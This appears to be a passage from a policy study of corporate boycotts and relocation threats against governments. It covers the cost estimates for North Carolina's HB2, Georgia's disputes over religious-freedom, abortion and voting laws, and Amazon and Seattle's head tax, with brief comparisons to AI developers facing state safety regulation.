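HB2 required people in schools and other government buildings to use the restroom matching the sex on their birth certificate. It also barred cities and counties from adding their own protections against discrimination, while state law gave gay and transgender people none. A lesser-known provision stopped local governments from setting rules on the minimum wage and paid family leave, as Doran (2017) explained in *HB2 has cost North Carolina hundreds of millions of dollars*. This provision may have saved some companies money.

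PayPal had just agreed to open an operations center in Charlotte with 400 jobs, but it cancelled the plan on April 5. A week later Deutsche Bank froze a plan to add 250 jobs to the 900 it had in Cary, near Raleigh. Its co-chief executive said the bank was "unwilling to include North Carolina in our U.S. expansion plans for now."

The sports leagues acted later. In July 2016 the National Basketball Association (NBA) took its 2017 All-Star Game away from Charlotte. In September the NCAA moved seven championship events out of the state. Within days, the Atlantic Coast Conference (ACC), a college league based in Greensboro, North Carolina, moved its football title game from Charlotte to Orlando.

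Dollar figures for these events are unreliable. One advocacy group valued the All-Star Game at $195 million, but PolitiFact found that this was the estimate for the 2015 game in New York. Charlotte officials had used the 2014 game in New Orleans as their comparison because that city is closer to Charlotte in size.

Republican legislators resisted, and a special session in December 2016 ended without a repeal. A commentary in Fortune (2017) took their resistance as a sign that business boycotts were becoming less effective.

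### How the Associated Press reached $3.76 billion

In March 2017, just over a year after HB2 became law, the Associated Press published the best-known estimate of its cost. Dalesio and Drew (2017), in *AP Exclusive*, estimated that HB2 would cost the state more than $3.76 billion in lost business by the end of 2028. They counted a business project only if interviews or public records showed that the company had dropped it because of HB2. VOA's *'Bathroom Bill' to Cost North Carolina More Than $3.76B in Lost Business* explains the method item by item.

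| Project | Planned jobs | Loss counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal, Charlotte | 400 | $2.66 billion | State economic model, to 2028 |
| Deutsche Bank, Cary | 250 | $543 million | Same model, to 2027 |
| CoStar, Charlotte | 732 | $250 million | Virginia's estimate from payroll, investment and other factors |
| Adidas, High Point | 160 | $67 million | Investment plus five years' pay |
| Voxpro, Raleigh | 500 | $52 million | Pay to 2020 |
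| Sports, conventions, concerts | – | $196 million | Figures from local tourism officials |

PayPal accounts for 71% of the total, mostly because of how the Associated Press calculated it. The AP counted about $6.7 million for each PayPal job but about $340,000 for each job at CoStar, a company that sells data on commercial property. North Carolina had run its 12-year model for PayPal and Deutsche Bank, as it does when it offers large tax breaks, but not for the other three.

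In *The Truth About the Economic Impact of North Carolina's 'Bathroom Bill'* (2017), Jamie Bryan Hall of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, broke down the PayPal figure. Hall reported that, under the state's model, the center would generate $207 million a year in sales, of which $30 million would go to employees and $28 million to other expenses. The remaining $149 million was profit, most of which would probably have left the state, because PayPal is a California company with shareholders around the world. Removing the profit cuts the PayPal item to roughly $750 million and the whole estimate to about $1.8 billion.

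Hall opposed the boycott, but others also doubted the figure. PayPal expected to pay about $20 million a year in wages in Charlotte, according to WFAE, a Charlotte public radio station. WFAE reported that some economists said at the time that the multiplier used to turn this into $200 million or more was too large.

The Associated Press thought its total was probably too low because it left out every project without firm numbers. Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Charlotte-based Bank of America, spoke of business leaders who had quietly gone elsewhere and worried about others nobody knew of. The list of projects is therefore probably too short, but the value of the biggest one is probably too high, and nobody can say which error is larger.

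Either way, the loss was a tiny part of the state's economy. Spread over 12 years, $3.76 billion is about $313 million a year, or 0.06% of an economy of roughly $500 billion. John Connaughton, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, called that "a rounding error" in The Washington Times (2017). Doran had put the loss at about 0.1%, using earlier estimates of $450 million to $630 million.

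### Whether anyone could measure the effect

A better estimate would compare North Carolina with similar states that passed no such law. The analysis most often cited against the Associated Press did not do this. Barry Boardman, an economist on the legislature's staff, plotted the state's output, employment and visitor spending and found no visible change while HB2 was in force. HB2's supporters presented this as proof that the law had no effect, but Boardman wrote in his memo that 12 months was too short for any proven method to detect one. The Washington Times (2017) reported that North Carolina set records for hotel occupancy and room rates in 2016, but both might have been higher without HB2.

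*The Effects of Religious Freedom Laws on Employment* compares counties in states with and without religious freedom laws and finds no effect on county employment. That result is relevant to laws like Indiana's, but few of the states with such laws faced a boycott, so the study can't measure what a boycott costs.

The evidence on events is better. *Hotel Demand Before, During, and After Sports Events* (Depken and Stephenson, 2018) used daily hotel records from Charlotte for 2005 to 2014. Two political conventions and the city's NASCAR races filled many more rooms than usual, but many other events had no detectable effect. The $196 million figure for cancelled events may therefore be too high, since other visitors would have taken some of the empty rooms.

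Even a careful comparison would probably miss a loss of 0.06%, because state growth rates vary by far more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to any boycott.

### The partial repeal of March 2017

By early 2017 the boycott had slowed. Doran noted on March 7 that few large cancellations had become public in recent months. But the NCAA was about to choose the sites of its championships through 2022, and North Carolina would get none while HB2 remained law, according to the Associated Press' *Bathroom bill will cost N.C. dearly* (2017). The state stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars more.

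Roy Cooper, the Democrat who had defeated McCrory in November 2016, cited the $3.76 billion estimate as a reason to repeal the law. Cooper and the Republican leaders reached a deal within days. House Bill 142 (HB 142) passed on March 30 by 70 votes to 48 in the house and 32 to 16 in the senate, and Cooper signed it the same day.

HB 142 repealed HB2, including the birth certificate rule. Only the legislature could still regulate access to shared restrooms, so no city could adopt its own policy. The law also barred local governments from passing ordinances on private employment or public accommodations, such as shops and hotels, until December 1, 2020. Charlotte therefore could not restore the protections that had started the dispute.

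The Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organization that had led the boycott, called the deal "shameful HB2.0" and urged the NCAA to stay away. A teacher of transgender students, writing in Fortune (2017), asked for a full repeal. California's ban on state-funded travel to North Carolina was still in place in 2020, according to MPI's *North Carolina's Tarnished Reputation* (2020).

The sports leagues accepted a partial repeal. The NCAA said in early April that it would "reluctantly" consider North Carolina again, and the NBA held its 2019 All-Star Game in Charlotte while the ban on local ordinances was still in force. In both states, the organizations that could withhold business stopped applying pressure once lawmakers had removed the most notorious provision, and the activists who wanted full protection lost their leverage.

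### Other explanations for the repeal

Besides the boycott, the most obvious explanation for HB2's repeal is McCrory's defeat by Cooper, who had opposed the law from the start. McCrory lost by only about 10,000 votes in a year when Donald Trump carried the state. But Cooper could not repeal the law alone, and Republicans held 74 of 120 house seats and 35 of 50 senate seats, enough to override a veto. McCrory's defeat could have frightened them into repealing it, but the boycott may have helped to defeat him, in which case the election was one of the ways the boycott led to repeal.

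The courts probably mattered less. Civil liberties groups sued within days of HB2's passage, and the US Justice Department sued in May 2016. In August a federal judge stopped the University of North Carolina from enforcing the restroom rule against three people, but the rule stayed in force for everyone else. Federal money was another worry. The Williams Institute, a research center on sexual orientation law, estimated that HB2 put as much as $5 billion at risk, including federal funds. The threat to federal funding had faded by the time of the repeal, because the Trump administration had withdrawn Obama-era guidance on transgender students in February 2017.

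Public opinion is the hardest to rule out. The ACLU, one of the groups that sued, argued after the election that the public dislikes such laws. Yet the voters who removed McCrory kept the legislature that wrote HB2. The Human Rights Campaign's *Newly Released Emails Reveal Damage Pence's Anti-LGBT RFRA Law Had on Indiana's Economic Climate* reports a poll in which 75% of Indiana residents thought the religious freedom law had hurt the state's economy. The group, which advocates for LGBT rights, paid for the poll, but if the finding is right, the boycott itself had turned many people against the law.

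The timing suggests that the NCAA had more influence on the repeal than PayPal did. The legislature kept HB2 for almost a year after PayPal left, and repealing it would not have brought PayPal back. Once a company has carried out its threat and made other plans, the state has nothing to gain from it by yielding. In March 2017, however, North Carolina could still be chosen to host NCAA championships through 2022 if it acted soon.

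Those championships were estimated to be worth far less than the office projects. But college basketball is very popular in North Carolina, and voters notice a missing tournament more easily than 400 jobs that never arrived. Legislators were probably responding to a political loss, which the economic estimates measure poorly.

### Why firms withheld events and unbuilt offices

Almost no company moved existing operations out of either state. Salesforce stopped its travel to Indiana but kept its Indianapolis offices. In North Carolina, Deutsche Bank kept its 900 staff in Cary, Bank of America stayed in Charlotte, and American Airlines kept its second-largest hub there. Dalesio and Drew found that the vast majority of large companies already operating in North Carolina made no public move to penalize the state.

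The firms that did act had little to lose. PayPal's planned complex would have cost $3.5 million, according to Facing South's *Why the HB2 boycott of North Carolina is working* (2016). The company later told WFAE that it had spread the jobs among its existing offices. Voxpro, an Irish customer service company, was considering three places and ruled out Raleigh before visiting. It chose Athens, Georgia. Adidas also chose Georgia, where the governor had vetoed a religious freedom bill the same month McCrory signed HB2.

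Events are even easier to move if the organizer has enough notice. The NCAA did not move the 2015 Final Four, which was days away and would have been very disruptive to relocate, but it raised doubts about future events. It had not yet awarded the championships it withheld from North Carolina in 2017, so it only had to pick another bidder.

Threats that are easy to carry out are also easy to believe, but they make it hard to tell whether a company acted on principle or for convenience. Dan Forest, North Carolina's lieutenant governor and a defender of HB2, said Deutsche Bank's expansion had been "a dead deal" before the law passed. The state's former commerce secretary pointed to the bank's financial trouble and doubted that it had put the 250 jobs anywhere else. Both men had political reasons to make these claims. CoStar would not confirm that HB2 played any role in its choice of Richmond,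 Virginia, which is nearer its Washington headquarters and offered slightly larger incentives. In emails to each other, however, Charlotte officials wrote that CoStar's chief executive had recommended Charlotte to the board, but the board backed out because of the bad publicity.

The Adidas case is the most convincing. In June 2016 a state recruiter wrote in an email that High Point had been the preferred site and was "being rejected solely on the basis of recent legislation." The recruiter had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and reporters obtained the email through a records request.

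### Boycotts over values and threats over costs

Neither Indiana's law nor HB2 required much of companies, so in the earlier model's terms, leaving would have saved them almost nothing in compliance costs. A boycott made sense for a firm only if the goodwill of its staff and customers, or its leaders' own convictions, outweighed the cost of moving. This explains why the firms gave up small and unbuilt projects. Bank of America would have needed an extraordinary amount of goodwill to justify leaving Charlotte.

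A safety law imposes costs on an AI developer, which gives it a stronger motive to resist than the boycotting companies had, though moving may not remove those costs. If it doesn't, the developer's threat to leave would also depend on reputation, but of a different kind, because Benioff was asking for residents to have more protection than the state wanted to give them, while a developer resisting an audit would be asking for less. Some of the developer's own employees might side with the state.

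An AI firm would also have fewer allies. PayPal's cancellation was one of dozens of boycotts, including those by the NBA, Bruce Springsteen and the state of California, and legislators faced all of them at once. It is hard to imagine a church or a basketball league boycotting a state for requiring AI companies to report safety incidents.

Indiana's leaders could also back down easily. They had always said the religious freedom act did not permit discrimination, so they could present the amendment as a clarification. A legislature that dropped the audit requirement from an AI safety law would be giving up something it had openly wanted.

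Officials in both states reacted strongly to losses that were tiny relative to the states' economies, because the losses were public and easy to blame on a particular law. A governor might react the same way to one cancelled data center.

Firms do not keep up such boycotts indefinitely, even when their cause is popular. More than half of the states have since restricted gender-related medical care for minors, and companies have responded far more quietly than they did to HB2, according to Axios' *How HB2's legacy reshaped N.C. and modern culture fights* (2026).

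## Georgia: one law vetoed, two laws kept

Companies protested three Georgia measures between 2016 and 2021 and stopped only the first. Republicans ran the state throughout and several of the same companies took part, so the three disputes are easier to compare with each other than with disputes in other states. The comparison isn't perfect, because Governor Nathan Deal handled the first dispute and Brian Kemp the other two.

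| Measure | When companies objected | What they withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 757, religious freedom (2016) | Before the governor decided | Nothing | Veto |
| HB 481, abortion (2019) | Mostly after signing | Very little | Took effect in July 2022 |
| SB 202, voting (2021) | Mostly after signing | One baseball All-Star Game | Law stayed; the game came in 2025 |

### The veto of 2016

HB 757 reached Deal in March 2016, a week before North Carolina enacted HB2. It would have let churches, religious schools and similar groups refuse to employ people, rent out property or provide services when doing so would conflict with their beliefs. It also included much of the wording of the federal religious freedom law. One clause ruled out using the bill to justify discrimination that federal or state law already banned, but Georgia had no general civil rights law, so the clause would have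 given gay residents little protection.

Atlanta was bidding for a Super Bowl at the time. Legislators had approved a $10 million sales tax exemption on tickets, which the National Football League (NFL) required of any host, the day before they passed the bill. The league then told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that state and local laws were "one of many factors" its owners might consider. The warning was vague, but the NFL had acted on one before, when it took the 1993 Super Bowl away from Arizona for failing to create a holiday for Martin Luther King Jr. It awarded the state the 1996 game once the holiday existed.

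Disney and its Marvel studio were more definite, saying on March 23 that if such a bill became law, "we will plan to take our business elsewhere" (Huddleston, 2016). Marvel had just made one film in Georgia and was shooting another. *Disney Will Stop Filming in Georgia if Gov. Signs Religious Liberty Bill* (Huddleston, 2016) also reports that Time Warner, which owned HBO, and many Georgia companies and sports teams urged a veto.

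Deal vetoed the bill on March 28, although he had until May 3 to decide. Deal (2016), in *Transcript*, said he could find no case in Georgia of the harm the bill was meant to prevent. The bill's supporters cited a photographer in New Mexico and a baker in Colorado, but both had broken state antidiscrimination laws, and Georgia had no such law. He thought the First Amendment protected religion well enough, and that a list of specific exemptions might accidentally lead to discrimination. Deal also mentioned the companies threatening to withdraw jobs and the believers questioning his character, and said he did "not respond well to insults or threats."

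But Brian Robinson, who worked for Deal for many years, told WABE in *A decade ago, Georgia's governor vetoed a religious liberty bill* that the decision was practical. By his account, Deal was not convinced the bill would hurt gay residents, though he thought companies might well leave just as Georgia was recovering from the recession.

Robinson's version is more believable on this point, since few governors would admit to giving in. But Deal had doubts before Disney spoke out. He had objected to an earlier Senate version, and legislators amended the bill on the day they passed it. The threats probably hardened his doubts into firm opposition. Two months after the veto, the NFL awarded Atlanta the 2019 Super Bowl.

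### What the studios said about the abortion law

Kemp signed House Bill 481 (HB 481) on May 7, 2019. It bans most abortions once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in the embryo, usually at about six weeks of pregnancy. The large studios said little for three weeks. Then Ted Sarandos, Netflix's head of content, told CBS News, "Should it ever come into effect, we'd rethink our entire investment in Georgia" (*Major studios rethink film and TV work in Georgia and other states*). Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said it would be "very difficult" to keep filming there. WarnerMedia, formerly Time Warner, said that if the law held it would "reconsider Georgia as the home to any new productions."

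None of the studios had promised to leave, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood is rethinking Georgia, sort of* (2019) pointed out. They had committed only to reconsidering if the law survived in court. WarnerMedia's statement also excluded anything it was already filming.

The studios were under pressure from actors, directors and their own staff, and these statements let them respond without moving any productions. They also had good reason to think the condition was unlikely to be met. NBCUniversal said it fully expected legal challenges to keep such laws from taking effect while the cases went on, and a federal judge did block Georgia's. A few people acted on their own. The director Reed Morano and the actress Kristen Wiig dropped plans to film in the state, while Jordan Peele and J.J. Abrams kept filming there and promised to donate their pay.

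In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. On July 20 a federal appeals court let HB 481 take effect (Fox News, *Georgia abortion law*), which met the studios' condition.

A week later, Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Universal were all still filming in Georgia, and none of them said it would change its plans, Fortune (2022) reported. They did offer to pay for employees who had to travel for an abortion. Film offices in several states knew of only one production, the small film *Eric Larue*, that had clearly moved because of an abortion law. It left Arkansas for North Carolina before shooting began.

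Film and TV productions spent $4.1 billion in Georgia in the year to June 2023, the second-highest total on record, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *TV, film producers spent $4.1 billion in Georgia fiscal year 2023* (2023). Netflix was especially active.

### The tax credit that kept them there

Georgia gives production companies that spend at least $500,000 in the state a tax credit worth 20% of that spending, plus another 10% if they help market Georgia, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2023). Most studios owe little Georgia tax, so they sell the credits to companies and people who owe more, usually for about 90 cents on the dollar. At the full 30% rate, a studio that spends $30 million in Georgia earns $9 million in credits, which it can sell for about $8.1 million, or 27% of what it spent.

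Several other states and countries offer similar deals, so a studio that left would lose the difference between Georgia's offer and the new one, plus the use of Georgia's crews and soundstages. Only California has more soundstage space. Georgia built up its crews and soundstages quickly. WUGA (2023) reported that the state's film industry was worth $135 million in the year before the legislature introduced the generous credit in 2008.

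A studio chooses a location for each film, so it could have finished its current work in Georgia and made the next film in New Mexico or Canada. That makes the studios more mobile than the owner of a data center. But they judged that the goodwill they would gain from leaving was worth less than Georgia's tax credits and film crews.

Georgia expected to give out $1.35 billion in film tax credits in 2024, and a Georgia State University study found that the state got back less than 20 cents on the dollar, according to Fortune (2024). If the study is right, the state budget would have been better off if the studios had left. Film workers would have borne the loss, and for that reason Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor in 2022 and a prominent supporter of abortion rights, argued against a boycott.

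### Why film spending fell later

Film spending in Georgia has since fallen by more than half, from a peak of $4.4 billion in the year to June 2022 to $2 billion four years later, less than in the pandemic year of 2020 (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia film and TV production spending slips to $2B, a 10-year low*). Those two figures alone do not show that the studios carried out their threat.

Direct spending on film and television in Georgia fell most sharply in the year to June 2024, by 37%. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Direct spending on TV, film plummets 37% in Georgia, hurt by strikes* blames the fall on the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes and industry-wide spending cuts. Sicurella attributes the continuing slump to smaller budgets, fewer new projects and better incentives elsewhere. Other American states are also losing work to foreign countries. The Georgia Department of Economic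 Development's *Georgia Productions Remain Steady as Competition Heats Up* (2026) adds that labor unions have been trying to keep productions out of Georgia.

None of these accounts mentions the abortion law. The timing alone doesn't rule out the law as a cause, because studios plan films long in advance and a decision made in late 2022 might not have reduced spending until 2024. The losses in other states are better evidence against it, since a boycott of Georgia would have helped its American competitors.

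### Baseball and the voting law

Kemp signed Senate Bill 202 (SB 202) on March 25, 2021, after Democrats had won Georgia's presidential vote and both its US Senate seats. Among other changes, the law requires identification for absentee ballots and limits ballot drop boxes. Democrats called it an attempt to stop Black residents from voting.

Delta Air Lines and Coca-Cola, two of Atlanta's best-known companies, came out against the law after it had passed, when their objections could have little effect. Republicans attacked them for criticizing the law, and its opponents complained that the companies had waited too long, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2021).

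On April 2, eight days after the signing, Major League Baseball (MLB) moved that July's All-Star Game from Truist Park, the Atlanta Braves' stadium in suburban Cobb County, to Denver. Its players' union had raised concerns about the law. The legislature did not change the law in response. As with PayPal's jobs in North Carolina, changing it would not have brought the game back.

Kemp also had political reasons to stand firm. He faced a Republican primary in 2022, and Donald Trump was attacking him for certifying Joe Biden's victory in Georgia. A fight with MLB over a Republican voting law probably helped him with primary voters. One political ad blamed the "radical left woke crowd" for the boycott, according to NBCLX's *Why the MLB All-Star Game Was Moved*. Atlanta Civic Circle (2021) reported that even Abrams, who opposed the law, was disappointed that the game had moved.

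MLB later awarded Truist Park the 2025 All-Star Game while SB 202 was still law. The Atlanta Braves (2026) told Cobb County that the week of events drew 250,000 visitors.

### How Cobb County lost "$100 million"

Cobb County's tourism bureau said the move would cost the local economy more than $100 million. It based this estimate on an "industry-standard" event impact calculator, according to the Marietta Daily Journal's *Leader McCarthy, Cobb County business owners, decry loss of All-Star Game*, and cited more than 8,000 hotel rooms that would no longer be needed.

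Shortly before the move, the county's finance director had used a different estimate, a benefit of between $37 million and $190 million, to justify a request for $2 million for security and transport at the game. When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution tried to find out where those figures came from, the county credited the Braves and MLB, the Braves credited MLB, and MLB said it had only collected the claims of earlier host cities.

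Some of those claims were based on earlier ones. Minneapolis forecast $75 million for the 2014 game partly because St. Louis and Kansas City had each reported $60 million. Minnesota officials later put the gain at roughly $21 million, but the $75 million forecast stayed on MLB's list.

*Estimating the Economic Impact of Major League Baseball's All-Star Game* (Baumann, Matheson and colleagues, 2021) used daily records from hotels within ten miles of the stadiums that hosted the game in Minneapolis in 2014 and Cleveland in 2019. It compared hotel occupancy around each game with an estimate of normal occupancy for the season, day of the week and baseball schedule. The excess was 9,930 room nights and $4.2 million in Minneapolis, and 7,163 room nights and $2.2 million in Cleveland. Adding typical visitor spending on food and other things gave a total of $3.9 million to $9.4 million per game.

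This method leaves out day visitors, people who rented private homes, and the further spending by businesses and workers who earn money from visitors. The economists thought this further spending might double the total at most. Daniel Rascher, a sports management professor, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that economists' models often miss small benefits and that the truth is probably "somewhere in the middle." That is a fair criticism of studies that use yearly data, but the daily hotel records were detailed enough to show a clear effect, which was much smaller than $100 million.

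Kemp and the legislature therefore kept SB 202 at a cost of perhaps $10 million or $20 million, most of which fell on one county. They didn't yield to the inflated figure, and Republicans could cite it against MLB. In 2025, local officials again expected the game to bring in $100 million, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *MLB All-Star game*.

### When the state punishes the company

States can also threaten companies. In February 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Delta ended a discount for National Rifle Association (NRA) members flying to the gun rights group's annual meeting. Casey Cagle, Georgia's lieutenant governor and a candidate for governor, vowed to block any tax bill that helped Delta unless the airline restored its ties with the NRA. Legislators then removed a sales tax exemption for jet fuel from a larger tax bill. The exemption would have been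 worth tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly to Delta.

Delta did not restore the discount, but it still got the tax break because Deal suspended the fuel tax that summer. On March 31, 2021, hours after Delta's chief executive called SB 202 unacceptable, the Georgia House voted to end the exemption again. The Senate finished its session without taking up the tax bill.

Florida went further in 2022, after Disney criticized a law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation in the early grades. Governor Ron DeSantis signed a bill to abolish the special district through which the company had largely governed the land around Walt Disney World since the 1960s. The legislature later kept the district but let the governor appoint its board. Disney sued, then settled with the district in March 2024, and the governor's appointees stayed in charge.

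Neither Delta nor Disney had threatened to leave in these disputes, and neither could easily have left. Delta's largest hub is in Atlanta, and Disney can't move its Florida theme parks. MLB had much less to fear from Georgia because its headquarters is in New York and it had only scheduled a game in the state. So retaliation works best against the firms whose threats to leave are least believable. A company with a finished data center is in Delta's position, since many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax and, unless a contract prevents it, a legislature can end that exemption after the company has built.

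### Why only the first threat worked

Deal could veto HB 757 by himself, without reversing anything he had done. Changing either of the later laws would have required the legislature to repeal its own work and Kemp to admit a mistake. Objections can still succeed after a governor signs a law, since Indiana and North Carolina both backed down at that stage.

The governors' stakes probably mattered more. Deal, in his second term, could not run again in 2018 and had never wanted the broadest version of the bill. Kemp had campaigned on a promise to sign a very strict abortion law and planned to seek reelection. The value of the law to the state's leaders (B in the earlier model) was far higher for Kemp, and a public fight with Hollywood or MLB may have raised it further.

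The 2016 threat was the only one that worked, and because it worked, no company had to carry it out. Nobody knows, therefore, whether Disney would have left. Its decision to stay in 2022 suggests that it might not have, but its 2016 threat was firmer than its later one. Disney said in 2016 that it would plan to leave, whereas Iger said in 2019 only that staying would be difficult.

Unfulfilled threats should make later ones less believable, and later events in Georgia fit that idea. In April 2025 Kemp signed a religious freedom law similar to the one Deal had vetoed. Local chambers of commerce opposed it mildly, and no large company threatened a boycott. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Kemp said "I'm not going to back down" if Georgia did lose business. But the studios' retreat is only one possible reason the law met so little opposition. About 30 states had such laws by then,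 companies were more worried about tariffs, and many had stopped taking sides on social issues. Robinson thinks even Deal would sign the bill today.

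## Seattle and San Francisco: a tower and a conference withheld

The companies that protested in Georgia would have paid little or nothing under the laws they opposed. Amazon had a more ordinary motive in Seattle in 2018, because the city council wanted to tax it. In San Francisco in 2023, Salesforce wanted cleaner and safer streets for its annual conference. Both companies were pressuring a city, which is easier to leave than a state because staff can keep their homes when a firm moves just across the city boundary.

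### The head tax and the paused tower

In the spring of 2018, Seattle's council was considering a "head tax" on large employers to pay for affordable housing and services for homeless people. Businesses with more than $20 million a year in Seattle revenue would pay 26 cents for each hour an employee worked, or about $500 a year for a full-time worker. The tax was meant to raise about $75 million a year.

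On May 1, two weeks before the final vote, Amazon told an editorial writer at The Seattle Times that it had paused planning for Block 18, a 17-story office tower, and was considering subletting all the offices it had leased in Rainier Square, a 58-story tower then under construction. The two buildings could have held about 7,000 Amazon workers, according to the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Amazon pauses Block 18, may sub-lease Rainier Square pending ‘head tax' vote* (2018). Amazon already had about 45,000 workers in the city.

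Amazon made an unusually precise siting threat when it named two buildings and said its decision was "pending the outcome of the head-tax vote." It also had alternatives to Seattle. Twenty cities were competing for its second headquarters, and it announced expansions in Boston and Vancouver that same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon flexes muscles over Seattle tax threat, halting construction* (2018).

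The council approved the $500 tax by five votes to four on Friday, May 11, according to The Week's *Seattle passes compromise antipoverty 'head tax' on big business*. Mayor Jenny Durkan threatened a veto, and the council needed six votes to override it. On Monday all nine members voted for a compromise of $275 per employee. This version would cover about 585 businesses, raise $47 million a year and end in 2023, according to the Seattle City Council's *Seattle Council Passes Tax on Business to Help Address Homelessness* (2018).

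Amazon resumed planning for Block 18 but said the council's hostility "forces us to question our growth here" (Meyer 2018, *Amazon ‘Questions’ Its Growth In Seattle After City Passes Watered-Down Tax*). The council repealed the tax by seven votes to two on June 12, less than a month after passing it and before anyone had paid it.

### What the tax would have cost Amazon

With 45,000 employees in Seattle, Amazon would have paid about $22.5 million a year at $500 per employee, or $12.4 million at $275. Fortune (2018) put the cost of the smaller tax to Amazon at about $12.5 million in 2019. Amazon made a profit of $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2018, so a year of the smaller tax would have cost it less than one day's profit.

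Rainier Square gives a rough guide to the value of Block 18. That project cost $570 million, and its main tower has 1.17 million square feet, or about $490 per square foot. At the same rate, Block 18's 397,000 square feet of offices and shops would have cost about $190 million. The true figure could be quite different, because Rainier Square also includes apartments and a hotel.

The tower was therefore worth about 15 times Amazon's yearly bill under the $275 tax. But cancelling it would have saved little tax, because Amazon would still have owed the tax on everyone it already employed in Seattle. Based on its floor space, Block 18 would have held about 2,450 of the 7,000 workers. Even at $500 each, the tax on them would have been $1.2 million a year, or 0.6% of the building's cost. In the earlier model's terms, s was only about 5%.

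Amazon only had to pause its $190 million building, not cancel it. The company owned the site and construction had not begun, so it lost almost nothing by waiting two weeks for the vote. If Amazon needed the building, it would probably not have canceled it to save $1.2 million a year. But it may also have worried about later increases, because the original proposal would have turned the head tax into a 0.7% payroll tax in 2021.

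### Why the council retreated twice

Amazon's threat probably explains much of the cut from $500 to $275. Durkan had taken no position on the tax before the announcement. The next day she said she was "deeply concerned about the impact this decision will have" on jobs, and offered to bring the council and business leaders together. Construction unions, whose members would have built the tower, broke with the service unions that supported the tax. The tax had only five firm votes on the council, so the council could not ignore the mayor.

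The repeal is harder to credit to the threat, since Amazon had already resumed work on Block 18. The immediate danger to the tax was a referendum. Opponents had collected 45,833 signatures, more than twice the number they needed to put the tax before voters in November. Amazon, Starbucks and Vulcan, a real estate company, had each given $25,000 to the campaign, according to GeekWire. Lisa Herbold, a council member who had helped lead the panel that proposed the tax, said "This is not a winnable battle" and voted for repeal because the polls were so bad.

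Another member gave a similar reason in the Seattle City Council's *My Vote on the Employee Hours Tax* (2018), predicting months of damaging conflict over a ballot measure the city might lose. Amazon's threat to stop construction may still have influenced some votes. Teresa Mosqueda, who voted against repeal, later recalled that it had seemed more important at the time than the company's threat to sublet Rainier Square. But a referendum would have endangered the tax even without Amazon's pause.

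### The space Amazon gave up anyway

In February 2019, eight months after the repeal, Amazon put its Rainier Square offices up for sublease. According to KUOW's *Remember Amazon's head tax 'threat'?*, a spokesman had told the Seattle public radio station earlier that month that the company would fill them. The headline of Government Technology's *Amazon Drops Seattle Office Project Citing Business Tax* attributes the decision to the head tax, but Amazon mentioned only its "space requirements" in its statement.

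Leaving cost Amazon little. The article, which Government Technology reprinted from The Seattle Times, estimated the rent at about $30 million a year, but downtown rents had risen by about $5 per square foot since Amazon signed the lease, so the company might even have made a small profit by subletting. The city also had little to fear, because only 7.1% of downtown office space was vacant and companies such as Google and Facebook were looking for more space.

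Kshama Sawant, the other council member who had opposed the repeal, said the news showed that "backing down to the bullying of corporations never stops their bullying." Amazon's plans may instead have changed for reasons unrelated to the tax. The council had given up $47 million a year without getting a commitment from Amazon to stay in the building.

Amazon did build Block 18. The building, now called Frontier, was finished in 2021, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Block 18 Amazon Frontier*. Despite its doubts about growing in Seattle, Amazon increased its staff there to 60,000 by 2020.

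### A larger tax and a move across the lake

Amazon's heavy spending on the 2019 council election backfired, according to Fortune's *Amazon considers relocating some employees out of Seattle* (2020). In July 2020 the council passed the JumpStart payroll tax by seven votes to two. The Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 126108* (2020) taxed the largest employers at 1.4% of the pay of each employee who earned between $150,000 and $400,000, and 2.4% for those who earned more.

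| Tax | Yearly cost for an Amazon employee paid $200,000 | Expected yearly revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tax as proposed (2018) | About $500 | $75 million | Cut after the mayor's veto threat |
| Head tax as passed (2018) | $275 | $47 million | Repealed before it took effect |
| Payroll tax (2020) | $2,800 | Over $200 million | In force since 2021 |

The payroll tax raised $248.1 million in its first year, GeekWire reported, more than five times what the city had expected from the head tax. Amazon's victory in 2018 saved it about $25 million in head tax over two years, before it began paying the much larger payroll tax. The pandemic, not the repeal alone, gave the council reason to pass the larger tax, since the city expected to lose between $210 million and $300 million in revenue in 2020.

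The new tax also gave Amazon a better reason to move. It applies only to employees assigned to Seattle, so a company can avoid it by moving a job across Lake Washington to Bellevue, which has no such tax. The employee can often keep the same house. In the model, s is 1 and M is small.

Amazon has moved many jobs to Bellevue. It opened offices there in 2017, before the head tax fight, and said in 2019 that it would relocate its worldwide operations division to the city. In 2020 it announced plans for 25,000 jobs in Bellevue. By 2025 it employed about 15,000 people there, while its Seattle staff had fallen to about 49,000, according to KUOW's *Amazon is no longer Seattle's top employer*. In January 2026 it filed permits for more towers in Bellevue, according to *Amazon Announces 16,000 Layoffs as Bellevue Office Expansion Continues* (2026).

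Taxes were one reason for the shift. A person familiar with Amazon's plans told Bloomberg in 2020 that offices outside Seattle would reduce the company's exposure to the city's taxes, and that employees were also tired of commuting. Amazon has since laid off thousands of people in the region, and some of the Seattle jobs it cut did not move elsewhere.

The Downtown Seattle Association, a business group, makes the strongest claim against the payroll tax in *JumpStart Promised Growth. Seattle Got an Economic Slowdown* (2026). It calculates that the tax costs employers at least $1,450 to $9,390 per covered job, depending on pay and company size. Downtown Seattle has lost about 30,000 jobs since 2020 while Bellevue has grown, and the association's president told GeekWire that Bellevue is "a pretty good control group."

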